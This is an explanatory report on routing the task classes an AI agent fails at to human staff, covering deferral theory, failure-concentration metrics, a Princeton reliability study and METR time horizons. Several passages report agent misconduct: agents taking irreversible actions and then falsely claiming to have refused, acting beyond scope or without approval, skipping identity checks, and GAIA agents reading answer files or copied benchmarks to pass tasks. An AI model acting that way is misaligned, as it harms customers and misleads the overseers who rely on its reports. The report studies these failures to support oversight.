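# Selective human fallback for AI agents: sending the kinds of task an agent fails at to people

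## What selective human fallback is and where the idea comes from

Selective human fallback means giving people the kinds of task an AI agent tends to fail at and leaving the rest to the agent. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to carry out a task in several steps with tools. An airline's agent, for instance, might look up a customer's booking, move it to another flight, charge the fare difference and send a confirmation. A company considering such an agent often has to judge it by a single figure, its average success rate on a set of test tasks.

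That figure alone doesn't show whether people could take over the failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. Suppose, for example, that an airline's agent gets 1,000 customer requests a day and fails at 100 of them. Group bookings make up 120 of the requests and 72 of the failures. If staff take over the group bookings, the agent's failure rate drops from 10% to 3.2%, or 28 failures in the remaining 880 requests.

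If the agent instead failed at one in ten requests of every kind, including group bookings, its overall success rate would still be 90%. Staff could still take over 120 requests, but whichever ones they took, the agent would fail at 10% of the rest, so the airline might as well choose them at random.

### Terms

A *task class* is a group of tasks that someone can recognise by features visible before the work starts, such as "changes to a booking for ten or more passengers". "Requests where the agent misreads the fare rules" may describe the failures accurately, but it isn't a task class, because nobody can see the misreading until the agent has made it.

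The *router* is whatever decides whether a task goes to the agent or to people. It can be a rule, a trained classifier or a person. In the airline's case, it could be a line of code that sends every booking for more than nine passengers to the staff queue.

*Coverage* is the share of all tasks left to the agent, here 880 out of 1,000, or 88%. *Selective risk* is the agent's failure rate on those tasks, here 28 out of 880, or 3.2%. Neither number means much alone, because an airline can lower selective risk by giving the agent almost no tasks, or reach full coverage by giving it every task and accepting the failures. The two numbers also don't measure how well the staff handle the 120 requests they receive, which researchers took some decades to account for.

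### Other ways of putting people, or better models, behind an agent

Selective fallback differs from the usual picture of "human oversight", in which a person approves each of an AI system's outputs before it takes effect. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe approval as the reverse of their own setting, in which a learned rule decides whether the machine or the expert makes the decision. Approval has the large advantage that it can catch scattered failures as well as those concentrated in certain kinds of task. But it would require the airline to carry out 1,000 reviews a day, 900 of them of work that was fine, and it would depend on reviewers staying alert throughout. Under selective fallback, staff do 120 tasks from start to finish and never see the other 880.

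Spot-checking is much cheaper but protects customers much less. If staff inspect a random 5% of the agent's finished work, they will find about 5 of the day's 100 failures, and the other 95 will reach customers. Spot checks are mainly useful for measuring where the agent fails. They belong alongside selective fallback, because an airline that has never inspected any outcomes can't know that group bookings are the problem.

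The third alternative passes hard work to a stronger model instead of a person. In *ReDAct* (2026), a recent example, a small model runs the agent, and a larger model chooses the next action when the small model is highly uncertain about it. If the larger model succeeds where the small one fails, this is probably a better choice than human fallback, because another model call usually costs less than an employee's time. A company still needs people for the tasks that both models fail at, so the failure rates that matter for human fallback are those of the best agent it is willing to pay for.

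### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of a machine that may decline a case goes back to the 1950s. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, which were often corrupted by deteriorated print or noise in the device. He treated each reading as a decision under uncertainty, in which the designer assigns a loss to each possible result (a correct reading, an error or a rejection) and the machine chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. His system had one channel for each character and another for rejections. He also offered a second criterion, which fixes the rejection rate and minimises the remaining errors.

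The rule is easy to derive in the simplest case, where the penalty is 1 for an error, *c* for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer. If the machine's best answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*. The machine should therefore answer when 1 − *p* is at most *c*, or equivalently when *p* is at least 1 − *c*. If the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of that for an error, the machine needs to be at least 80% sure. *Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for language-model agents that can either act or ask a human, with the human's labour as the penalty for rejection. It proves that this threshold is the only optimal one if the agent's probability estimates are accurate.

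Chow returned to the subject in 1970 with a general account of how the error rate and the rejection rate trade against each other. Both papers suppose that the designer knows the underlying probabilities in full, which in practice no designer does. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what a system can achieve when it has to learn from a finite sample. Their selective classifier is a pair of functions, *f* and *g*. The first gives an answer for an input *x*. The second, the selection function, is the probability that the system accepts *x* and answers at all, and in most practical systems it is simply 1 or 0. Their definitions of coverage Φ and risk *R* are the source of the two terms above:

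Φ = E[g(X)]

R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ

Here *Y* is the correct answer, ℓ is the loss from a wrong one, and E is the average over all the inputs the system will meet. If the input is a task and the loss is replaced by success or failure, these quantities become the airline's 88% and 3.2%.

This work added the habit of looking at the whole curve of risk against coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener give the example of a user who demands an error rate of at most 2%. From the curve, that user can see whether any selection meets the demand and how much coverage remains if one does. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes this "bounded-improvement" approach, which maximises coverage under a ceiling on risk, from Chow's approach, which assigns a cost to each outcome. The bounded-improvement approach probably suits a company whose contract promises a maximum error rate,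 while Chow's probably suits a company that knows what its mistakes cost.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also found a limit to avoiding errors by declining to answer. They studied a favourable setting, without noise, in which one of the candidate rules is perfect. If there are finitely many candidates, the learner can guarantee zero errors and still answer a good share of cases by answering only where every candidate that fits the training data agrees. With infinitely many candidates, this can become impossible. Even when the rules are straight lines separating two groups of points, there are distributions of data for which a learner must reject every case to guarantee zero errors. Anyone who hopes to route away *all* of an agent's failures should therefore expect a large drop in the share of tasks the agent handles.

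The work described so far assigns a fixed penalty when the machine declines a case and does not model what happens to the case afterwards. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) includes that next step. Its system has a model that either predicts or passes, and a downstream decision-maker who must then decide, perhaps with extra information and perhaps with biases. The paper proposes training the model on the errors of the two together, an approach it calls *learning to defer*. The formal change is small, replacing the older objective's constant penalty for each pass with the decision-maker's loss on that case. The paper proves that the old objective is the special case in which the decision-maker does equally well on every case.

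Their example is a melanoma detector that is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. Under Chow's rule it passes such cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain guess. The airline can make the same mistake. If staff fail at 5% of group bookings, handing them over cuts the day's total failures from 100 to 34. If group bookings are so complicated that staff fail at 70% of them, the total rises to 112. The agent's selective risk is 3.2% either way, so a dashboard that tracks only the agent would show a success.

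Madras and colleagues reported that models that defer made the whole system more accurate and less biased. Because they had trouble getting real decision data, they simulated the decision-makers, so their experiments are better evidence that deferring can help than of how much it helps.

Mozannar and Sontag gave the method a firmer theoretical basis. They train a classifier together with a "rejector" that chooses between classifier and expert, and they need only a sample of the expert's past decisions. If all errors are equally bad and the expert's time is ignored, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. This rule has no fixed confidence threshold. A classifier with 60% confidence should keep the case if the expert is right half the time, while one with 95% confidence should defer to an expert who is right 99% of the time. An extra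 term can account for the expert's time. Their training objective has a minimum that agrees with the deferral rule, which was not true of earlier proposals for more than two categories.

They also show why training the two parts together can help. In a toy case, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the classifier can draw only a straight line. A classifier trained alone fits one line to both groups and separates the classes in neither. Trained jointly with the rejector, it leaves the larger group to the expert and classifies the smaller one correctly. Most companies that deploy agents cannot use this result because they rent the model rather than train it, so they can design only the router. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study this setting in *To Defer or Not to Defer*, where the language model is fixed and the system learns only when to send a query to a queue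 of experts. However, they assume the experts are always right, while Madras and colleagues allowed for expert error.

### When the system acts instead of answering

All of these theories concern a system that gives one answer to one input. A classifier can discard an answer when its confidence is too low, and nothing in the world has changed. But an agent rebooking a flight may already have cancelled the old one and charged the card by the time it becomes doubtful at its seventh step. *ReDAct* identifies two main differences, which are that an agent's errors accumulate over an episode and its actions have irreversible effects. For example, an agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will fail nearly one in ten tasks of twenty steps.

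An agent also has many more moments at which it could hand a task over. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju observe that every tool call or committed change is an implicit choice to go ahead without asking. Agents do not always make that choice in time. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, both before a task begins and when they discover a problem partway through. It records a failure called "post-hoc abstention", in which an agent carries out an irreversible action and then claims to have refused. A person who receives such a task has to repair what the agent did before finishing the work, and may not know at first that anything needs repair.

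For this reason, it matters who decides to hand over a task. *GLiDE* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions with fixed options, distinguishes deferral, which the caller imposes from outside using any threshold, from abstention, in which the model itself has learned to choose "I don't know". For agents, deferral corresponds to a router outside the agent, and abstention corresponds to *escalation*, the agent's own decision to pass a task to a person before or during the work. *READY or Not* (2026), which concerns the deployment of agents in companies, cautions that "indeterminate" can be the correct result of a task and should not be counted as a failure or a call for help.

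Selective human fallback relies mainly on the router and on what is visible at the start, which makes it somewhat less precise. Chow's rule requires the probability that a particular answer is right, but there is no answer to assess before the agent has taken a step. The router instead uses the agent's record on that class of task. Because the agent has failed at 60% of group bookings, the router treats the next one as having a 60% risk of failure. Every task in the class gets the same treatment, so the airline's staff spend part of each day on 48 group bookings that the agent would have handled correctly.

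### Four conditions

The arrangement works only if four things are true at once.

1. **The agent's failures are concentrated.** Some kinds of task must fail far more often than others. The airline's case is a good one because 12% of the requests hold 72% of the failures.

2. **The router can recognise the failing classes in time.** That means before the work starts, or at the latest before the first step that nobody can undo. A pattern that an analyst finds in last month's logs counts only if the incoming request already carries the sign of it.

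3. **People do better on those classes, at a cost the operator can bear.** Hard tasks are often hard for everyone, so somebody has to measure the staff on the same tasks as the agent. Even where staff do better, their time has a price, and for each class there is a break-even failure rate below which it is cheaper to leave the work with the agent and put up with its mistakes.

4. **The pattern lasts long enough to act on.** The airline needs time to collect enough outcomes to see the pattern, then to write the rule and train staff for group bookings. If a new version of the model fixes group bookings in the meantime and starts to fail at refunds, the staff are trained for the wrong work.

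## Measuring whether failures are concentrated or scattered

Finding out whether an agent's failures are concentrated requires counting them by task class. For example, a hypothetical online shop receives 10,000 customer requests a month, in five task classes. The shop is choosing between two agents and has tried each for a month, checking the outcome of every request.

| Task class | Requests | Agent A fails on | A's failures | Agent B fails on | B's failures |
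|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 10% | 400 |
| Address change | 2,500 | 2% | 50 | 10% | 250 |
| Simple refund | 2,000 | 3% | 60 | 10% | 200 |
| Multi-item refund | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 10% | 100 |
| Disputed charge | 500 | 70% | 350 | 10% | 50 |
| All requests | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 |

Both agents fail 1,000 times, so both have an average success rate of 90%. Multi-item refunds and disputed charges make up 15% of the requests, but they account for 85% of Agent A's failures and only 15% of Agent B's. If the shop gives these two classes to people, 8,500 requests remain. Agent A fails on 150 of them, or 1.8%, while Agent B fails on 850, which is still 10%.

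### How much of the variation lies between classes

With five classes the table is enough. With fifty, or with several possible ways of drawing them, it helps to have one number for how well the classes separate success from failure. A natural choice is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between classes. Score each request 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it succeeds. If the overall failure rate is *f*, the variance of these scores is *f*(1 − *f*), which for both agents is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. This variance splits exactly into two parts:

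f(1 − f) = Σ w_c (f_c − f)² + Σ w_c f_c (1 − f_c)

Here *w_c* is the share of requests in class *c*, and *f_c* is the agent's failure rate in that class. The first sum measures how far the classes' failure rates are from the average, and the second measures the variation left within classes. For Agent A the first sum is 0.0398, about 44% of 0.09, and the two bad classes contribute 0.034 of that sum. For Agent B the first sum is zero because every class has the average failure rate.

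The share is only 44%, even though A's failures are easy to route around, because A also succeeds on half of the multi-item refunds and 30% of the disputed charges. The class of a request therefore still leaves much doubt about its outcome. The share would reach 100% only if the agent always failed in some classes and never failed in the others. It measures how well the class predicts a single outcome. The other two figures, 85% of the failures in 15% of the requests, are more useful to a shop that wants to know how many failures it can remove and how much work people would have to take on.

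Small samples make any agent's failures look more concentrated than they are. Suppose the shop had checked only 50 requests in each of Agent B's classes. Each observed failure rate would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the best and worst of the five classes would typically differ by about 10 points by chance alone, which is enough to make one class look bad. A fresh sample usually shows whether a bad class is real, because Agent A will still fail on around 70% of disputed charges, while the failure rate in B's apparently bad class will fall back towards 10%.

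### Failures that recur and failures that come and go

The variation inside a class can come from two kinds of behaviour. Agent A fails on half of the 1,000 multi-item refunds. It might fail on the same 500 however often it tried them, or it might have an even chance of failing on each request, and the monthly table would look the same in both cases.

Failures can therefore follow three patterns. They can be concentrated in classes of task that a router can recognise. They can recur on particular tasks that share no feature visible beforehand. Or they can vary between runs, so that the same request fails on one attempt and succeeds on the next with nothing changed. A real agent probably has some of each, and the variance divides the same way, into variance between classes, between tasks of the same class, and between runs of the same task.

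These kinds of failure call for different remedies. People can take over a recognisable class of tasks. When failures vary from run to run, the shop can try again, as long as it can detect the failure and undo the first attempt. If B's failures are independent from one run to the next, a second attempt reduces its failure rate from 10% to 1%. If B instead fails on the same tenth of the requests every time, a second attempt doesn't help. The shop can then try a different model, or look for a new task class among the failed requests.

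Someone has to run the same task several times to tell recurring failures from run-to-run ones. Rabanser and colleagues summarise such repeated runs in a score they call *outcome consistency*:

C = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)²

*T* is the number of tasks, and *p_t* is the agent's success rate on task *t*. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. The variance between runs of one task is p(1 − p), and (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so the run-to-run part of the total variance is (1 − C)/4.

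At one extreme, Agent B always fails on the same tenth of the requests. Every request then contributes 1, so the average is 1. At the other extreme, it has a 10% chance of failing on each request. Every request then contributes (0.9 × 2 − 1)² = 0.64, so the average is 0.64. The run-to-run variance in that case is (1 − 0.64)/4 = 0.09, which equals the total variance.

Estimating success rates from a handful of runs pushes the score upwards on average. A task with a 90% success rate has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five of five runs, which would make it look perfectly consistent. Over five runs, tasks with this success rate score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64. With *K* runs, the expected score is C + (1 − C)/K, where C is the underlying score. An evaluator can therefore estimate C as (K × score − 1)/(K − 1), which is correct on average.

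The Princeton group deliberately leaves this correction out. It explains on its dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, that the score should describe the runs it observed, not estimate a hypothetical population of runs. The group also reports there that the formula it used before the final version of its paper was wrong. That formula gave a score of 0 to every task whose runs weren't unanimous, even one with four successes out of five. With five runs, it would have given the randomly failing version of Agent B about 0.59. Figures from the preprint are therefore too low and can't be compared with the current ones.

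A high outcome consistency does not prove that anyone can draw useful task classes. The version of B that always fails on the same tenth of the requests has a perfect score of 1, but its failures are spread evenly over all five classes. If the shop sends any of those classes to people, B still fails on 10% of the remaining requests. If Agent A's chance of failing on each request is exactly the failure rate of that request's class, A's outcome consistency is about 0.80. Yet the shop can easily divide the work between A and its staff, which it can't do with B.

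Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails on a "fixed, identifiable subset of tasks" allows targeted debugging and safe deployment behind guardrails. That seems right, but outcome consistency measures only whether the subset is fixed, not whether it is identifiable. When the same task recurs exactly, as with a report that an agent compiles every night, a fixed failure is also identifiable because the operator can keep a list of failed tasks. Customers' requests rarely repeat exactly, so such a list would rarely include a new request.

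The score also means little without the agent's accuracy. An agent with the same success rate *a* on every task has a consistency of (2a − 1)², which is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0 at 50%. A score of 0.7 is therefore close to what chance would produce at 90% accuracy, but at 50% it is strong evidence that the agent keeps failing the same tasks.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant to answer by browsing the web, reading files or running code, and an answer counts only if it matches the reference. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want flights booked, changed, cancelled or refunded, and the agent succeeds if it leaves the airline's database in the correct state. Cuadron and colleagues had found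 errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 verified ones.

According to the paper, each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the models' sampling temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in their output, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. They also repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with simulated tool faults and with changed data formats. After finishing a task, each agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100.

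Overall, accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but reliability rose only a little. The gains in reliability were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, though they say differences in difficulty or in the evaluation may contribute.

The table below gives some of the individual scores. Higher is better in every column, and a discrimination of 0.5 is no better than chance. The scores for Google's models come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, and GPT-5.5's scores on GAIA come from the *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The rest come from *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

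| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
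| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

#### Consistency

Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low across all the models, meaning that agents often solve a task in some runs but not in others. GPT-5.5's consistency score of 0.60 on GAIA implies that it had mixed results on at least four tasks in ten. But an agent with the same accuracy whose failures were purely random would have scored only about 0.25 over five runs, so a good part of GPT-5.5's failures do recur on the same tasks.

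Inaccurate agents can be very consistent. Claude 3 Haiku solved a fifth of the τ-bench tasks and still scored 0.76 for outcome consistency, mostly by failing on the same tasks each time. The least accurate agent on GAIA, with 12.9% of answers right, has the same outcome consistency as Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 79.2%. The study observes that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, but some of that consistency comes from repeatedly failing the same tasks. It may also be true, as Rabanser and colleagues suggest, that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task.

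The τ-bench scores allow a rough estimate of how many failures recur. GPT-5.5's published accuracy of 79.5% corresponds to 62 successes in 78 attempts, or three attempts at each of the 26 tasks. Five attempts per task, the number given in the paper, cannot produce that accuracy. With three attempts, a task's consistency score is 1 if all the results were the same and 1/9 if they were mixed, so the published consistency of 0.829 means that exactly five tasks had mixed results. GPT-5.5 failed 16 times in all, so it must have failed every attempt on either two or three tasks. Those tasks account for six or nine of the 16 failures.

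By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2, an older model, never solved seven or eight tasks, which account for 21 or 24 of its 31 failures. Each model has seven or ten failures on tasks with mixed results. The newer model's improvement therefore comes almost entirely from fewer recurring failures. If this pattern held generally, better agents would be harder to back up by sending certain kinds of task to people, because their remaining failures would depend more on chance.

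It isn't clear that this pattern is general. Tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash never solved accounted for between 18 and 24 of its 32 failures. For Gemini 3.5 Flash the figure is 9 of 15, so the share has not clearly fallen. The sample also has only 26 tasks, and an agent that fails all three attempts at a task may well succeed on a fourth.

Repeated runs with identical wording can also overstate how much a failure depends on the task itself. When the Princeton group reworded the instructions as a hurried user might type them, with typos and abbreviations, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69% of its accuracy on GAIA and GPT-5.5 kept 91%. A request that fails five times in one phrasing might therefore succeed in another, and it is hard to define a class of tasks by how customers phrase them.

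#### Calibration and discrimination

If an agent could tell which tasks it had got wrong, an operator would not need to sort tasks into classes to find the failures. The study measures two aspects of this ability. Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate. Discrimination is the share of pairs, each made up of one successful and one failed task, in which the agent was more confident about the successful task.

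The difference between calibration and discrimination matters when deciding which work to hand over. The shop's Agent B could be perfectly calibrated by stating 90% confidence every time, but the shop would learn nothing about which requests to check. If Agent A stated the success rate of each request's class (99% for order status, 30% for disputed charges and so on), it would also be perfectly calibrated, with a discrimination of about 0.91. None of the models in the table comes near that figure.

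Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some recent models. For example, between versions 2.5 and 3.5 of Google's Flash models, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence is closer to its actual accuracy on average, but it is much less useful for identifying which answers are wrong.

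Part of the improvement in calibration may also be a by-product of higher accuracy, because an agent that always reports 100% confidence has a calibration score equal to its accuracy. On τ-bench, the Flash models have accuracies of 59.0% and 80.8% and calibration scores of 0.60 and 0.81, and both have discrimination close to chance. Both models would get results like these if they reported near-certainty almost every time and the newer one was right more often. GPT-5.5 did better, with a calibration score of 0.89 at an accuracy of 79.5%.

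The group also checked how discarding the lowest-confidence answers affected accuracy. On GAIA, it modestly improved accuracy for most models. On τ-bench, it helped most models no more than discarding answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had confidence scores that modestly helped identify their failures. This seems slightly inconsistent with GPT-5.5's discrimination of 0.72, though with 26 tasks, a handful of outcomes can change either measure.

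The study collected confidence ratings only after the agent had finished. A person could use these ratings to decide which completed work to inspect, but they are not evidence that an agent can recognise a hard task before starting it, which routing requires.

#### Severity

The measures so far count every failure equally, whether the agent left a question unanswered or refunded the wrong amount. To account for severity, Rabanser and colleagues also had GPT-4o read the record of each task and look for broken rules. On τ-bench, violations included making changes the customer hadn't authorised, charging or refunding incorrect amounts, skipping identity checks and giving in to pressure to bend a policy. They gave each violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity.

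Wrong amounts of money were the most common violation across all the models. The newest models broke far fewer rules. Princeton gives Claude 3 Haiku a compliance score of 0.359, meaning that it broke at least one rule in about 64% of cases, with an average severity of 0.70. For GPT-5.5, Princeton's scores imply violations in about 6% of cases, with an average severity of 0.60, so violations became about ten times rarer but only slightly less severe. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate, which fits these averages, since four medium violations and one high one also average 0.60. The GPT-5.5 average probably comes from about five attempts.

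An operator who measures concentration only by counting failures may overlook a class of tasks with few failures, some of them very harmful. The decision about which classes go to people has to account for how harmful failures are.

#### Limits of the study

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. They used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do. They also used only one scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step) for each benchmark, and another might produce a different profile. They used a language model to judge safety violations, which introduces errors of its own, and their choice of metrics is partly subjective. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in practice, because some need more randomness to reach their best accuracy.

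The metrics also leave a gap for selective fallback because they compare tasks and runs but hardly compare kinds of task. The exception is GAIA's three difficulty levels. Accuracy fell with each increase in difficulty for every model. Outcome consistency fell steadily with difficulty for some models but rose for others, probably because they failed the harder tasks every time.

Benchmark errors also affect measurements of recurring failures. If the answer key is wrong, a competent agent fails on every run, and its failures look perfectly consistent. When the Princeton group removed the 24 faulty airline tasks, accuracy and calibration both rose significantly, since agents no longer appeared overconfident about tasks they had done correctly. On GAIA, the risk was that agents would pass tasks without solving them. The group reports that agents could read the correct answers from a file, and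 that in many cases they went straight to websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. It blocked both routes before producing its final results.

A company's own records can be misleading in the same way. If the shop's staff log a disputed charge as a failure whenever the customer is still unhappy at the end, the agent will seem to fail at disputed charges even if it applies the policy perfectly. Somebody should read a sample of the failures in a class before drawing conclusions from its high failure rate.

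### Failure by task length

GAIA's difficulty levels roughly follow the number of steps a task needs, from one or two at the lowest level to six or more at the highest. Length is an attractive basis for a routing rule because it applies to almost any kind of work. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, which one can write as:

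p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The *50% time horizon*, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β describes how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 1.

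On this logistic curve, success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, but real agents occasionally fail on very easy tasks. The model assigns almost no probability to failure on a very short task, so a few such failures can flatten the whole fitted curve and shift the estimates for tasks of other lengths. Any routing rule based on length will also miss these failures, because it leaves very short tasks with the agent.

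The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that the agent has the same chance of going fatally wrong in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, halving with each additional *h* minutes:

p = 2^(−t/h)

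The arithmetic is the same as for errors that accumulate over an agent's steps, with minutes in place of steps. From an agent's half-life alone, the model predicts 80% success on tasks about a third as long as the half-life and 99% success on tasks about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a half-life of an hour, so the model predicts 80% success on tasks of about 19 minutes, reasonably close to METR's figure of 15 minutes.

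Gus Hamilton later fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last. It adds one parameter, κ, to Ord's formula:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, the hazard is constant. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton's fits favoured values below 1, and Ord revised his proposal to say that the hazard appears to decline with length instead of staying constant.

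The next table compares the three models for an invented agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. The values β = 1 and κ = 0.6 are illustrative. The last column gives the longest task the agent may keep if its failure risk on each task must be at most 5%.

| Model | Failure at 1 minute | At 15 minutes | At 60 minutes | At 4 hours | Longest task for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, β = 1 | 1.6% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 3.2 minutes |
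| Constant hazard | 1.1% | 16% | 50% | 94% | 4.4 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 5.8% | 26% | 50% | 80% | 47 seconds |

A rule that sends long tasks to people removes many failures under all three models. It works best if the hazard is constant. In that case the agent fails on nearly all four-hour tasks, so people rarely get a task the agent would have completed. Among short tasks, the risk of failure falls almost in proportion to length, so an operator can roughly halve it by halving the length limit.

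With a declining hazard, the rule works less well for both long and short tasks. In the example, people take over four-hour tasks of which the agent would have finished one in five, while the agent keeps one-minute tasks and fails on nearly 6% of them. Lowering the limit also helps less, because halving the length of a short task reduces its risk by only about a third. The logistic model gives similar results for long tasks and predicts fewer failures on short ones, but it is least reliable for short tasks because agents occasionally fail at easy ones.

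All three models are set to agree at 60 minutes, and they differ most on short tasks. An operator who knows only an agent's published 50% horizon therefore can't tell how reliable the agent is on short tasks, and would do better to measure its failures on them directly. The operator also has to estimate a task's length from the request alone, whereas METR could time people doing the work.

A declining hazard also has more than one possible explanation. METR's data record which tasks succeed but not when an attempt goes wrong, so the decline is inferred by comparing tasks of different lengths. Agents may become less likely to fail once they are well into a task. But the decline would also appear if every task had a constant hazard and some kinds of task were riskier than others. The risky kinds would account for most of the failures among short tasks, and the successes among long tasks would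 come increasingly from the safe kinds. In that case the apparent effect of length partly reflects the kind of task, and a rule based on length alone sends people long tasks of a safe kind while leaving the agent with short tasks of a risky kind.

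## Dividing the work into classes that predict failure

A rule based on length uses only one of the things an operator can see before the work starts. Task classes can combine several of them. An operator can draw the classes in five steps:

1. List features that are visible before the start.
2. Group past tasks by those features.
3. Estimate the agent's failure rate in each group.
4. Split groups that mix easy and hard tasks, and merge groups that don't differ.
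5. Test the finished scheme on tasks that played no part in drawing it.

### Choosing features

Tasks could first be divided by the type of request, the tools the agent will need, the probable length of the work and whether anyone can check the result. The last of these matters because developers can most easily train a model on tasks that a program can score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of AI capability rose faster after reasoning models appeared in 2024. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify.

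Tasks might also be classed by how they are worded. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade coding tasks on how precisely they describe the error, whether they hint at the solution and how much specialist knowledge they require. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) covers 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and records a description of each task, its environment and the actions available to the agent.

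Some features that seem likely to predict failure predict it poorly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found no significant correlation between the price of a freelance coding job and the success of OpenAI's o1 model. Video length also only weakly predicted how well models answered questions about a video, probably because a longer video doesn't make a question take more steps to answer.

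An operator has to use the value each feature had when the task arrived. Suppose the online shop has a field for the cause of a refund, which staff fill in after closing the case. The field may predict past failures very well, but it is blank on every new request.

### Task classes and failure modes

A task class describes what someone asked for, whereas a *failure mode* describes how the work went wrong. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 failure modes drawn from Reddit posts about AI agents. Among 163,487 posts, an automated classifier found 4,367 in which an agent had departed from what its user expected. The failure modes include exceeding the scope of a request, acting without approval and falsely claiming to have done something.

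None of these categories can serve as a task class, because a false claim of success can follow almost any request. The list also leaves out failures where the agent wasn't capable of the task, and task classes probably capture those failures best.

Failure modes are still a good source of ideas for classes. OSWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate a computer through its screen. Its developers examined 550 failed examples and, as METR reports, found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. "Tasks that require clicking on a screen" is a usable class because anyone can identify such tasks in advance, even though nobody can foresee the inaccurate clicks themselves.

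*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both kinds of grouping. In the benchmark, agents must find and repair security flaws in 250 code repositories without being told what the flaw is. Success rates differ by programming language and by type of flaw. A company could send repositories in a particular language to people, but it couldn't do the same with authentication flaws, one of the two hardest types, because nobody knows a flaw's type until somebody has found it.

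An analyst who reads only failures can easily define a class that doesn't predict them. Suppose the shop's Agent A failed on 500 multi-item refunds and handled 500 correctly, and 300 refunds in each group involved a discount code. A fails on half of these refunds with or without a code, but an analyst who saw only the failures would find a code in most of them and might choose "refunds with a discount code" as a class.

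### Grouping, splitting and merging

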